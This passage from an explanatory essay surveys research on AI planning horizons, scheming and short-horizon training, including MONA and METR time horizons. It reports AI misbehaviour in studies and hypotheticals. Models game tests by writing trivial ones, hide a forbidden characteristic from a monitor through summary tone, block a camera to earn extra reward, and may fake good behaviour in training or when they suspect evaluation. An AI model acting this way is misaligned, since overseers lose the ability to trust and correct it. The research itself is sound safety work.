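A model that predicts the next step well doesn't necessarily lead to good plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) tested three versions of LeWorldModel, a neural network that predicts how a simulated scene will change after an action. The scene has two rooms joined by a door. A planner samples many sequences of actions, uses the network to predict where each would end, and chooses one that ends close to the goal. Each goal was a position from a recorded run, either 25 or 100 frames after the starting point, and the planner had 50 steps to reach it.

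| Version | One-step error | Success at 25 frames | Success at 100 frames | Average final distance at 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 40.5 |
| The developers' release | 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 122.5 |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | none | 18% | 0% | 111.1 |

An error of 1 would mean the predictions were no better than assuming that nothing moves. More accurate versions did better on nearby goals. On distant goals, the two most accurate versions reached the goal more often than random actions but finished further from it on average. Allowing 150 steps raised the early version's success rate to 80%, but the other two succeeded only 14% and 26% of the time.

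The two accurate versions tended to overshoot. Singh suggests, but didn't test, that a sharper model may lead the planner to choose extreme actions, which the score doesn't penalise until the end of the plan. The planner also looked ahead only five blocks of five steps, so it often had to judge a partial route by its distance from the goal, which is a poor guide when the way to the goal leads through a door somewhere else.

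This is weak evidence about world models in general. Singh tested three versions on one task, with one training run per version and 50 attempts per result. The two accurate versions also received three frames of the recent past, while the early version received only one, which could explain the difference. Another result from the same project shows how fragile such comparisons are. On one version, the planner reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than goals in the other room, a highly significant difference. On the corrected version, it reached goals in the same room 6 points less often, and the difference was no longer significant.

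### When extra depth buys control

Looking further ahead helps an agent when important consequences come late, its evaluation doesn't already reflect them, and its model stays accurate for long enough to predict them. In the six-cell corridor described earlier, an agent without a value function won't set out for the prize until it can look five moves ahead, and looking further adds nothing. If the agent's model were right about each move only 80% of the time, it would predict all five correctly in about a third of cases.

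In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for features of an environment that limit how much a shallow planner can lose when its model is accurate. Some of these features depend only on the rewards, and others only on how actions change the state. The value of planning deeper therefore depends on the task as well as the agent.

The planning horizon alone is thus a poor measure of an optimizer's strength. The two are still likely to rise together, because more data, better background knowledge and more computing time all make longer plans worthwhile. A limit on planning depth would have little effect on a weak planner, which can't use the extra steps well. It would hold back a strong planner more, unless its value function were good enough to make up for the missing depth.

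## Whether training on short horizons keeps an AI's aims short

A good value function can make up for a shallow search, so limiting how far ahead an AI searches doesn't limit how far ahead its goals lie. Developers could instead train the AI on short episodes, so that nothing beyond the next few minutes or hours affects its reward. This makes the AI safer only if its goals don't extend past the end of the episode.

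### The episode that training rewards

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether advanced AIs might behave well in training in order to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developer calls an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action during which its consequences can affect how training changes the system. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because no update can depend on anything that happens after 1 July.

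A developer who confuses the two may expect too much from short episodes. The usual training of language models also favours early computation that helps to predict later tokens, even if the prediction of each token is called an episode. Selection among short-sighted learners can have a similar effect, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma experiments described earlier.

The incentivized episode limits the rewards, but the system's goals may extend beyond it. Suppose a developer trains a system to collect gold coins within ten minutes. It could learn to value collecting coins in those ten minutes, or it could learn a beyond-episode goal, such as collecting as many coins as possible over all time. If it never has to choose between coins now and coins later, both goals produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion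 years and so can't have selected people for caring about the next trillion, though some people do care about it.

### Two routes to longer goals

A goal that extends beyond the training episode might arise by itself. "Solve this maths problem" has no built-in time limit, and a system that gets five minutes for the problem may still care afterwards whether anyone solves it. A system may also measure time in keystrokes or simulated steps, so a limit it learned in training may not match any fixed period outside. Once a system with a longer-term goal understands that it is in training, it may decide to earn high rewards so that training doesn't change the goal and it can pursue it later, a strategy Carlsmith calls scheming.

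Alternatively, training might create the long-term goal because scheming earns more reward. Suppose a system's desire to satisfy its curiosity during the episode distracts it from its task. Training could replace the curiosity with a more useful goal. It could also extend the curiosity into the indefinite future, which would give the system a reason to do the task well for now. Carlsmith doubts that training would find this second solution, because training works by tiny adjustments that each have to raise the reward, and curiosity that lasts a few minutes longer doesn't lead to scheming. Similarly, no tiny change to the brain of someone who wants to spend time with their family would make them devote themselves to the distant future. He doesn't rule this out, since people have poor intuitions about what many small steps can achieve, as doubts about the evolution of the eye showed.

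The main argument against both routes is that training exerts no direct pressure towards beyond-episode goals. By definition, consequences after the incentivized episode never affect the updates, and a system that cares about them loses reward whenever this distracts it from the task. For example, a system given five minutes to solve a maths problem would score badly if it spent them writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century. Developers can also create such conflicts on purpose, by offering a coin-collecting AI more coins later in exchange for coins now and penalising it for accepting.

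This pressure may be weak, however. If a beyond-episode goal conflicts with the training reward in one episode in a thousand, and reduces the reward in that episode by a tenth, it lowers the average reward by only 0.01%. Deliberate tests also become less reliable once the system understands its training, because a system whose goal is to collect coins over all time may take the coins now to keep that goal from being changed.

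Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than people, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied long tasks. This is a personal estimate based on arguments, not experiments. He suggests training on shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to lower the probability.

### Why long tasks raise the odds

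A month-long episode puts no more direct pressure on a system to care about the distant future than a five-minute one. Carlsmith still expects longer episodes to make goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, because the system gets practice at thinking about distant consequences and predicts them better, so less would have to change for it to become a schemer. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a system that already cares about the next year would more easily come to care about the indefinite future. Longer episodes are risky even without such goals, since a system that wants only this month's reward has a reason to join any attempt to seize control of the rewards if it would benefit within the month.

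Developers may also use short episodes to produce long-term goals. A company that wants an AI to maximize profit over a year can't wait a year for the result of each attempt, but it can reward actions that its managers expect to raise profit. If this works, the AI will care about consequences that never affected its training. But the managers may not be able to tell which long-term goal they have produced. A plan that makes the company successful in three years may look the same to them whether or not it harms outsiders.

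### Whether a short objective can produce a long-term goal

Barak and Edelman are more optimistic. They argue that short-term training will consistently produce a long-term goal only if that goal is correlated with, or causally related to, the training objective. Their example is an AI that learns to write software that passes given tests. Once in use, it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score on that task and then get high scores on later ones. Barak and Edelman call this worry unfounded, because training maximized the score on each task separately, not the total over tasks that the AI set for itself.

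They find a real case in GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model trained to predict the next token. If a text repeats "blah", the first few repetitions are very improbable, but after ten or so the next one is almost certain. Suppose the loss is 15 bits for each of the first ten repetitions and 0.01 bits for each later one. The total for a thousand repetitions would be about 160 bits, compared with 3,000 for a thousand words of ordinary text at 3 bits a word. A model that chose its output to minimize total loss would write "blah" endlessly, but GPT-3 doesn't.

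The example shows that a system doesn't automatically start adding up rewards across the units it was trained on. It is weaker evidence about what systems learn from their own actions, because GPT-3 learned from text that people had written and so had no chance to discover the trick. The goal of collecting coins over all time also meets Barak and Edelman's condition, since it correlates perfectly with the ten-minute objective. They ask whether every powerful system would develop a long-term goal, because they think humans would lose control only if that happened, whereas Carlsmith is concerned that one system might. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman concede that training on short episodes could accidentally produce long-term goals, but they expect this to be easier to avoid than misalignment in a system meant to have long-term goals.

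### Approval in place of later rewards

In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested short-horizon training on a task much like Barak and Edelman's. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in ways its designers wouldn't want, and focused on hacks that need at least two steps. People may fail to recognise such a hack even when they see it.

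MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It keeps the first reward in the usual discounted sum and replaces the later ones with an overseer's judgement:

ordinary objective = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

MONA objective = R₁ + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without observing what the action leads to. Training treats each step as a separate episode, so a reward at step 2 never reinforces the action at step 1.

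Approval plays the same role here as the value of the next state in the Bellman equation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy for the whole task if the overseer's estimates equal the true optimal values, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the estimates equal the values of following that expert's policy. A system trained this way can therefore outperform the people it learns from, though it improves on their judgement by only one step.

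Another theorem describes what each kind of agent has a reason to influence. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling it. In a cause-and-effect diagram, this requires a path from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward in its objective. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, only the current reward and current approval count, so the agent has no control incentive over later states or rewards.

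The proof follows almost immediately from the diagram, so the theorem holds only where the diagram is accurate. In particular, the approval must not depend on later events. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising.

### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, which poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better code, although both methods used the same rewards. The pattern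 held over ten training runs per method. Farquhar and colleagues had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at such problems for training to improve it.

In the second test, the same model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its summaries alone. A monitor penalised any mention of a characteristic that the decisions were not supposed to depend on. The researchers built the data so that permitted information predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and the forbidden characteristic predicted it every time. Ordinary training led the model to encode the characteristic in the tone of its summaries, where the monitor missed it. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using the characteristic, and changing the characteristic made no difference to its decisions.

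The third test, Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid, earning 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and losing 0.01 for each step that doesn't push one in. The designers want one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees one go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes. If the intended route took 6 steps and the hack took 20, the agent would earn 0.95 points for the intended route and 1.82 for the hack.

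Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the results that Farquhar and colleagues released for a small neural network:

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

One of the three ordinary training runs in the paper didn't learn to hack, so ordinary training doesn't always lead to hacking. Farquhar and colleagues used a version without a neural network to vary how many steps ahead training optimized. Longer horizons made hacking more likely. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be longer without leading to hacking. Outside a toy environment, nobody would know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

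The approval in this test was unusually good, because Farquhar and colleagues calculated it from a policy that already did the task perfectly and as intended. The programming and loan tests used crude approval, which makes them better evidence in this respect, but each had only two steps.

### When outcomes affect the approval

An overseer could improve its estimates by seeing what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task by having an unchanging copy of the model finish each episode and using the resulting reward as approval. Hacking returned because the model learned to convey the forbidden characteristic through the tone of its summaries, and the copy responded to it.

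Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval. The safest is for overseers to consider how they would finish the task themselves and approve only steps that would help them do so. This is also the most restrictive, so the researchers expect that overseers should often just predict how useful a step will be. Overseers could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might notice a hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without revealing the hack. At the other end of the range, overseers let the AI finish the task and base their approval on the reward it gets, which is the same as ordinary training.

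Keeping outcomes out of training can stop an AI from learning good strategies that its overseer does not recognize. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an AI trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking developers could usually still notice and correct. They expect reward hacking to become harder to notice and correct. They also warn that training against a weak monitor selects for behaviour that the monitor misses, much as a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA among the methods against deception by AI agents, along with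 a proposal to limit the training pressure on a model's written reasoning so that people can still monitor it.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to choose steps that are small enough to evaluate and too small for the system to do unacceptable harm in one. For a very capable system, these steps might have to be very small.

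A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean less long-term success. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step problem in which an agent that optimizes one step ahead earns 91 points in total, while one that optimizes two steps ahead earns −91. The first agent does better because the higher immediate reward happens to lead to the better ending. Similarly, a myopic agent could complete a hack longer than its horizon if the early steps happened to be rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, which seems right for rare accidents.

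### Learned approval

In practice, an overseer would often be another trained model. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox by training two simple classifiers, one to predict whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it would lead to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the approval was exact.

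This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent hardly learned to do anything, and an agent that can't push one box into a hole is unlikely to push in two. The run lasted 1,536 steps, about 1/650 as many as in the original experiments, and most configurations had only one run. Longer training might make the agent more useful, or it might bring the hacking back. Heath concludes that the main difficulty is now building approval models good enough to use with MONA, rather than showing that MONA can work.

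### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, had earlier proposed a physical limit on what an agent could gain from the outside world. Their agent, in the sealed room described earlier, exchanges text with a human operator, who gives it rewards. The episode ends when the operator leaves. The agent maximizes only the current episode's reward, and it can't affect anything outside until the door opens. By then it has received all of that reward, so outside power is of no use to it.

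This design avoids the gap between rewards and goals that worries Carlsmith. The agent calculates which plan would earn the most reward before the episode ends, using the world model it considers most probable, rather than picking up a goal during training. But that model could be wrong, and an agent that mistakenly believed events outside could still affect its reward would have a reason to influence them. Cohen and colleagues therefore argue only that, under stated assumptions, the agent almost certainly loses any such ambition eventually. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, gives only informal arguments about its behaviour before then.

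The agent learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes. The more the agent expects to learn from the mentor, the more often the mentor takes over. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the mentor's share of episodes shrinks towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. No real computer could run the agent, because it has to consider an enormous number of possible worlds, including an accurate simulation of the real one.

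The room also doesn't make the agent's advice safe to follow. Suppose the operator leaves with a design for a new drug. The agent had no reason to hide a plot in the design, but it also had no reason to prevent harm that would appear ten years later, except as far as the operator checked for such harm before giving the reward.

### Removing an incentive

MONA stops training from rewarding plans whose benefits come later, but a system may already be disposed to make such plans. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if developers give a model a lasting character, it may pursue hacks that its training doesn't encourage. However, when they started MONA training in Camera Dropbox with an agent that always hacked, it unlearned the habit in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task.

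That agent couldn't hide its habit, but a model that understood its training could choose the steps its overseer approves of and keep a different goal for later. The three tests of MONA couldn't detect this, because they gave the models nothing to gain after the episode. Similarly, a developer who wants an exemption from the proposed ban on long-term planning agents couldn't establish what its system wants by proving that every training episode was short, because that would only show what the developer rewarded.

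The approval may even teach long-term goals. An overseer who rewards steps that seem useful in the long term acts much like the managers who reward actions they expect to raise next year's profit. A system could respond by seeking approval at each step, pursuing the outcome the overseer has in mind, or pursuing a similar outcome that the overseer can't distinguish from it. MONA is meant to keep a system's foresight within what its overseer understands, not to make the system short-sighted.

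Success then depends on how well the overseer can judge distant consequences. Carlsmith describes a favourable case, in which someone doesn't know how to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year but can recognise a good next step. An AI that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion would then do best by suggesting steps that work. If the person can't tell good steps from merely plausible ones, the AI may produce plans that look good but fail. Carlsmith points out that such plans are at least not designed to help an AI take over. The harder case arises when a rival lets an AI act on steps that no overseer can evaluate. If those steps work, anyone who insists on understanding each one first will fall behind.

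## How far ahead current AI systems work and plan

How soon AI systems will take steps that no overseer can evaluate depends partly on how long a job they can finish and how far ahead they plan. METR's measure of the length of job they can finish is growing about tenfold a year. There is less evidence about planning, and it mostly comes from older models. Researchers have barely begun to measure how far into the future these systems' goals extend.

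### From timed people to a time horizon

METR's measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt each task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in 4 hours and the other in 9, the task counts as 6 hours long. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used until May 2026, so it used an expert's figure for those.

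An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂ (task length)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, so they are zero when those chances are equal. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2 to the power α/β.

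An agent may be much less reliable than its horizon suggests. With a horizon of 27 hours and an invented β of 0.6, an agent would succeed at 35% of 54-hour tasks and 80% of 5.4-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 8 minutes. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks.

A model can succeed at half the tasks of a given length without having an even chance on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

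### The November 2026 figures

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models reach a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 it was about an hour. METR needed the harder tasks because it considers measurements above 16 hours on its older suite unreliable.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could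 be as short as about 12 hours or as long as 62. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 equals little more than four months of progress. Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

Small technical choices affect time-horizon estimates more as models approach the top of a task suite. In a March 2026 note, METR said that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models.

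It is unclear how much of this ability carries over to work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Long-range strategy is closer to these tasks than to debugging, since nobody can immediately check whether a research direction was a good choice.

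Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data from inside AI companies. Forecasters estimate the METR-style horizons from the same models' scores on a wider set of benchmarks. At 80% success, these estimates are 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's own internal work and 41 times the one at Google. At the current rate of doubling, a factor of 33 is about 18 months of progress. Some of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a task, while an employee who knows the code may finish the same job much faster. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, and METR has found that agents do worse when tasks are messy. The 27-hour figure is therefore good evidence about well-specified software work but a poor guide to how much of an employee's week an AI can take over.

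### Running time, planning depth and goals

Suppose an agent takes one hour, in 400 actions of nine seconds each, to finish a task that would take a person 27 hours. If it chooses each action after reading the result of the last, it may never plan more than a step or two ahead, and its goal may not extend beyond passing the tests.

A system can also search far ahead or run for a long time and still have a short task time horizon. A chess program can search dozens of moves ahead and fail every task in METR's suite. A help-desk agent can run for months answering questions that would each take a person five minutes. The 88 hours spent on the Navier–Stokes proof were running time, and they can't be converted into a task time horizon because nobody timed skilled people on the same job.

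Models usually write out their reasoning and can build a plan in the text, but planning is harder to observe when a model writes nothing down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the 50% horizon of OpenAI's model without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solves nearly all the available tasks. *Think Fast*, an earlier study of the same tasks, predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. These horizons measure difficulty in human time, so they don't give a number of steps. Overseers who rely on reading a model's reasoning have reason to track these horizons, because they can't read a plan that the model never writes down.

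### Agents that commit too early

A more direct way to study planning is to give an agent a choice that looks good now but turns out badly later. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts. An invented example is "In which country was the film's director born?" The right route goes from the film to the director, then to a birthplace, then to a country. A link from the film straight to "country of production" looks like a shortcut but leads to the wrong answer. The researchers gave the agent a part of the database guaranteed to contain a correct route, so failures would come from the agent's choices and not missing information.

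They compared four ways of choosing. Single-step choice takes whichever link the model rates highest. Beam search keeps several partial routes but ranks them by the same ratings. Simple lookahead tries out some continuations before each choice. The researchers' method, FLARE, simulates routes of up to three steps, has a language model compare them, and passes the results back to the first step of each route. It then takes one step and plans again. The last column shows average accuracy on CWQ, the question set with the lowest scores of the three they used.

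| Method | Takes the trap at step 1 | Average step of first error | Recovers after first error | Accuracy on CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Beam search took the trap more often than single-step choice did, so considering more options doesn't help an agent that judges them all by how they look now. All the methods did equally well when the agent was forced to make the correct first move, and all of them failed when it was forced into the trap. Looking ahead could make up for a weaker model. In one of the two agent frameworks tested, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.9% on CWQ with FLARE, while the much stronger GPT-4o scored 68.6% with single-step choice. In the other framework, both scored about 58%.

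Looking ahead works better when the agent considers only a few actions at each step. FLARE limits its search to a few actions that the model proposes. Without this limit, its accuracy fell from 74.9% to 69.5%, and it needed 61,000 tokens instead of 21,000 to match the original accuracy.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that step-by-step choice can be arbitrarily bad. For any rating that prefers one action to another, there is an environment where following the rating earns nothing and another route earns a reward of any size you choose. This proves less than it seems to, because in practice, performance depends on how much of the future a model's ratings already take into account. The golfer who knows the value of every position loses nothing by choosing one stroke at a time, while a planner that looks exactly three steps ahead can fall into a trap that closes at the fourth.

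One result from the FLARE study suggests that training can build much of this ability to plan ahead into the model itself. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, a standard step-by-step agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and the same agent with FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without an explicit search. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, and developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. The study shows a weakness in the models it tested, but we can't infer from it how large that weakness is in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

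### Where agents fail as tasks get longer

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined somewhat newer models, versions of GPT-5 and Claude. It measures a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, from the first search to the checkout, even if an agent takes 50 actions trying to do it.

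The study lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as checking permissions before changing a file, or by joining separate tasks into one job. METR would count a joined job as several short tasks, so a "long" task in this study may not be long by METR's measure. Joined jobs do test whether an agent can keep track of several goals at once, which METR's definition leaves out.

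The researchers collected more than 3,100 attempts at tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, planning and memory errors made up a larger share of failures. One database agent, for example, deleted the backup before it had finished moving the data. Agents also forgot restrictions given at the start. The length at which success collapsed depended on the type of task. A robot that reliably moved one block could fail completely when a job needed three steps in a row, while web agents could handle about three.

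"Planning error" is a broad category. It includes the deleted backup, where looking one step further would have helped, but also a web agent that looked for the most popular answer without sorting the answers by popularity, which it needed to do immediately. Another language model assigned most of the labels, and the researchers checked it against people on only 40 attempts. It agreed well with the human labels, although the human labellers agreed less well with each other. The finding that planning and memory fail first is plausible, but it doesn't show how many steps ahead the agents were looking.

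### The model and the software around it

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model's tools, stores its notes and restarts it after errors. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can finish, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. They list how much the model and the harness each contribute to this length among the field's most important open problems.

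The question may have no single answer, because the two parts interact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents have these horizons:

| | Simple harness | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| New model | 8 hours | 12 hours |

The gain credited to each change depends on which is made first. Improving the harness first would triple the horizon and switching to the new model would then double it, whereas switching models first would quadruple the horizon and improving the harness would then raise it by only half. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test every model in every harness. METR picks a suitable harness for each model after trials on a small set of tasks, so its horizons measure the model and harness together.

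Chen and colleagues also distinguish three places where an agent can keep the information it needs for a long task: the text the model is currently reading, notes and summaries the harness keeps for the rest of the task, and a store that persists across tasks. This stored information can affect the agent's goals as well as its ability. A model may retain nothing between sessions, but if its harness opens every session with a file containing the goal "double the firm's revenue by 2030", the agent as a whole pursues a goal several years away, which an evaluator would miss by testing the model without the file.

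### Running a simulated business

Tests that simulate months of running a business look more like long-range planning than coding tasks do. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine, and charged them a fee of $2 a day. The models had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the money. Each of these jobs is easy, but a full run could take more than 20 million tokens.

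Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but its worst run ended with less than the $500 it started with. Every model had runs that went wrong. Some agents misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and others drifted into long digressions from the business and rarely recovered. The breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's context filling up, so Backlund and Petersson doubted that lack of memory caused them. These models are now far behind the best ones.

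Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of planning far ahead. If the machine sells 10 cans a day and deliveries take four days, an agent can keep it stocked all year by ordering whenever 40 cans remain, which requires looking only four days ahead. The simulation mainly tests whether an agent can keep applying sensible rules for a long time. To test longer foresight, the designers could offer purchases that pay off late. A second machine that costs $600 and earns $5 a day recovers its price after 120 days, so an agent trying to end with the most money should buy it with 200 days left but not with 100.

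### What models say about waiting

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested how language models weigh the present against the future. Models chose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later, and the researchers fitted discount curves to the answers. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices better than a geometric one. Larger models generally came closer to hyperbolic discounting, which makes preferences reverse as a date approaches.

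Only questions about long delays can clearly separate the two curves. Suppose a model is indifferent between $100 now and $150 in a year. Both curves can fit that answer. For a delay of five years, the amount equivalent to $100 now is about $760 on the geometric curve and $350 on the hyperbolic one.

A language model's choices between money now and more money later may be weak evidence of its own preferences. The model has no use for money, and it learned from text by people who do, so it may be predicting what a person would reply. Goli and Singh, in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (2024), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave less patient answers than people. The models' answers were more patient in German and Mandarin, whose grammar marks the future less strongly, than in some other languages. If the answers reflected a stable concern for the future, they shouldn't depend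 on the language of the question.

Neither study gave the models tasks in which waiting had a disadvantage, so they don't show whether a model's stated patience predicts how it acts. The two may well differ, since a model that states a preference for $100 today may still spend hours on a task because a user asked it to, and one that expresses concern for future generations may write code that breaks within a month.

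### A direct test of goal horizon

A behavioral test of how an agent discounts would need the agent to give up something now for a later benefit, and the evaluator would need to be able to vary when that benefit arrives. For example, a coding agent could spend an extra hour on a repair that will save three hours of maintenance later. If it does so when the saving comes within six months but not when it comes later, its discount factor is about 0.83 a month. With that factor, it would also spend an hour to save ten hours up to about a year later. If it refuses to do so when the saving is eight months away, a single discount factor doesn't describe its choices.

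An agent could make the same choices without having a long-term goal. It may think that its user wants durable code, so the evaluator has to vary the instructions and include some that give no hint about the future. An agent may also pass up the saving because it fails to foresee it. If the evaluator tells the agent exactly what each option will lead to, and when, the agent doesn't need to forecast, and the evaluator can distinguish a short planning horizon from a short goal horizon.

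Some of the benefits must arrive after the agent's run has ended, when no one will score it. METR's tasks can't meet this requirement, since a program checks the result as soon as the agent stops. The evaluator also has to repeat the test in different roles and with different harnesses, because a preference that appears only when the agent plays a careful engineer may come from the role rather than the agent.

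The hardest condition to meet is that the agent mustn't recognise the test. An agent with a distant goal could choose the quick repair whenever it suspected that evaluators were testing for patience. Evaluators could instead study records of ordinary work, where agents already choose between quick and lasting repairs. But they couldn't vary when the benefit arrives, and they would have to wait months to learn whether a repair had saved time.
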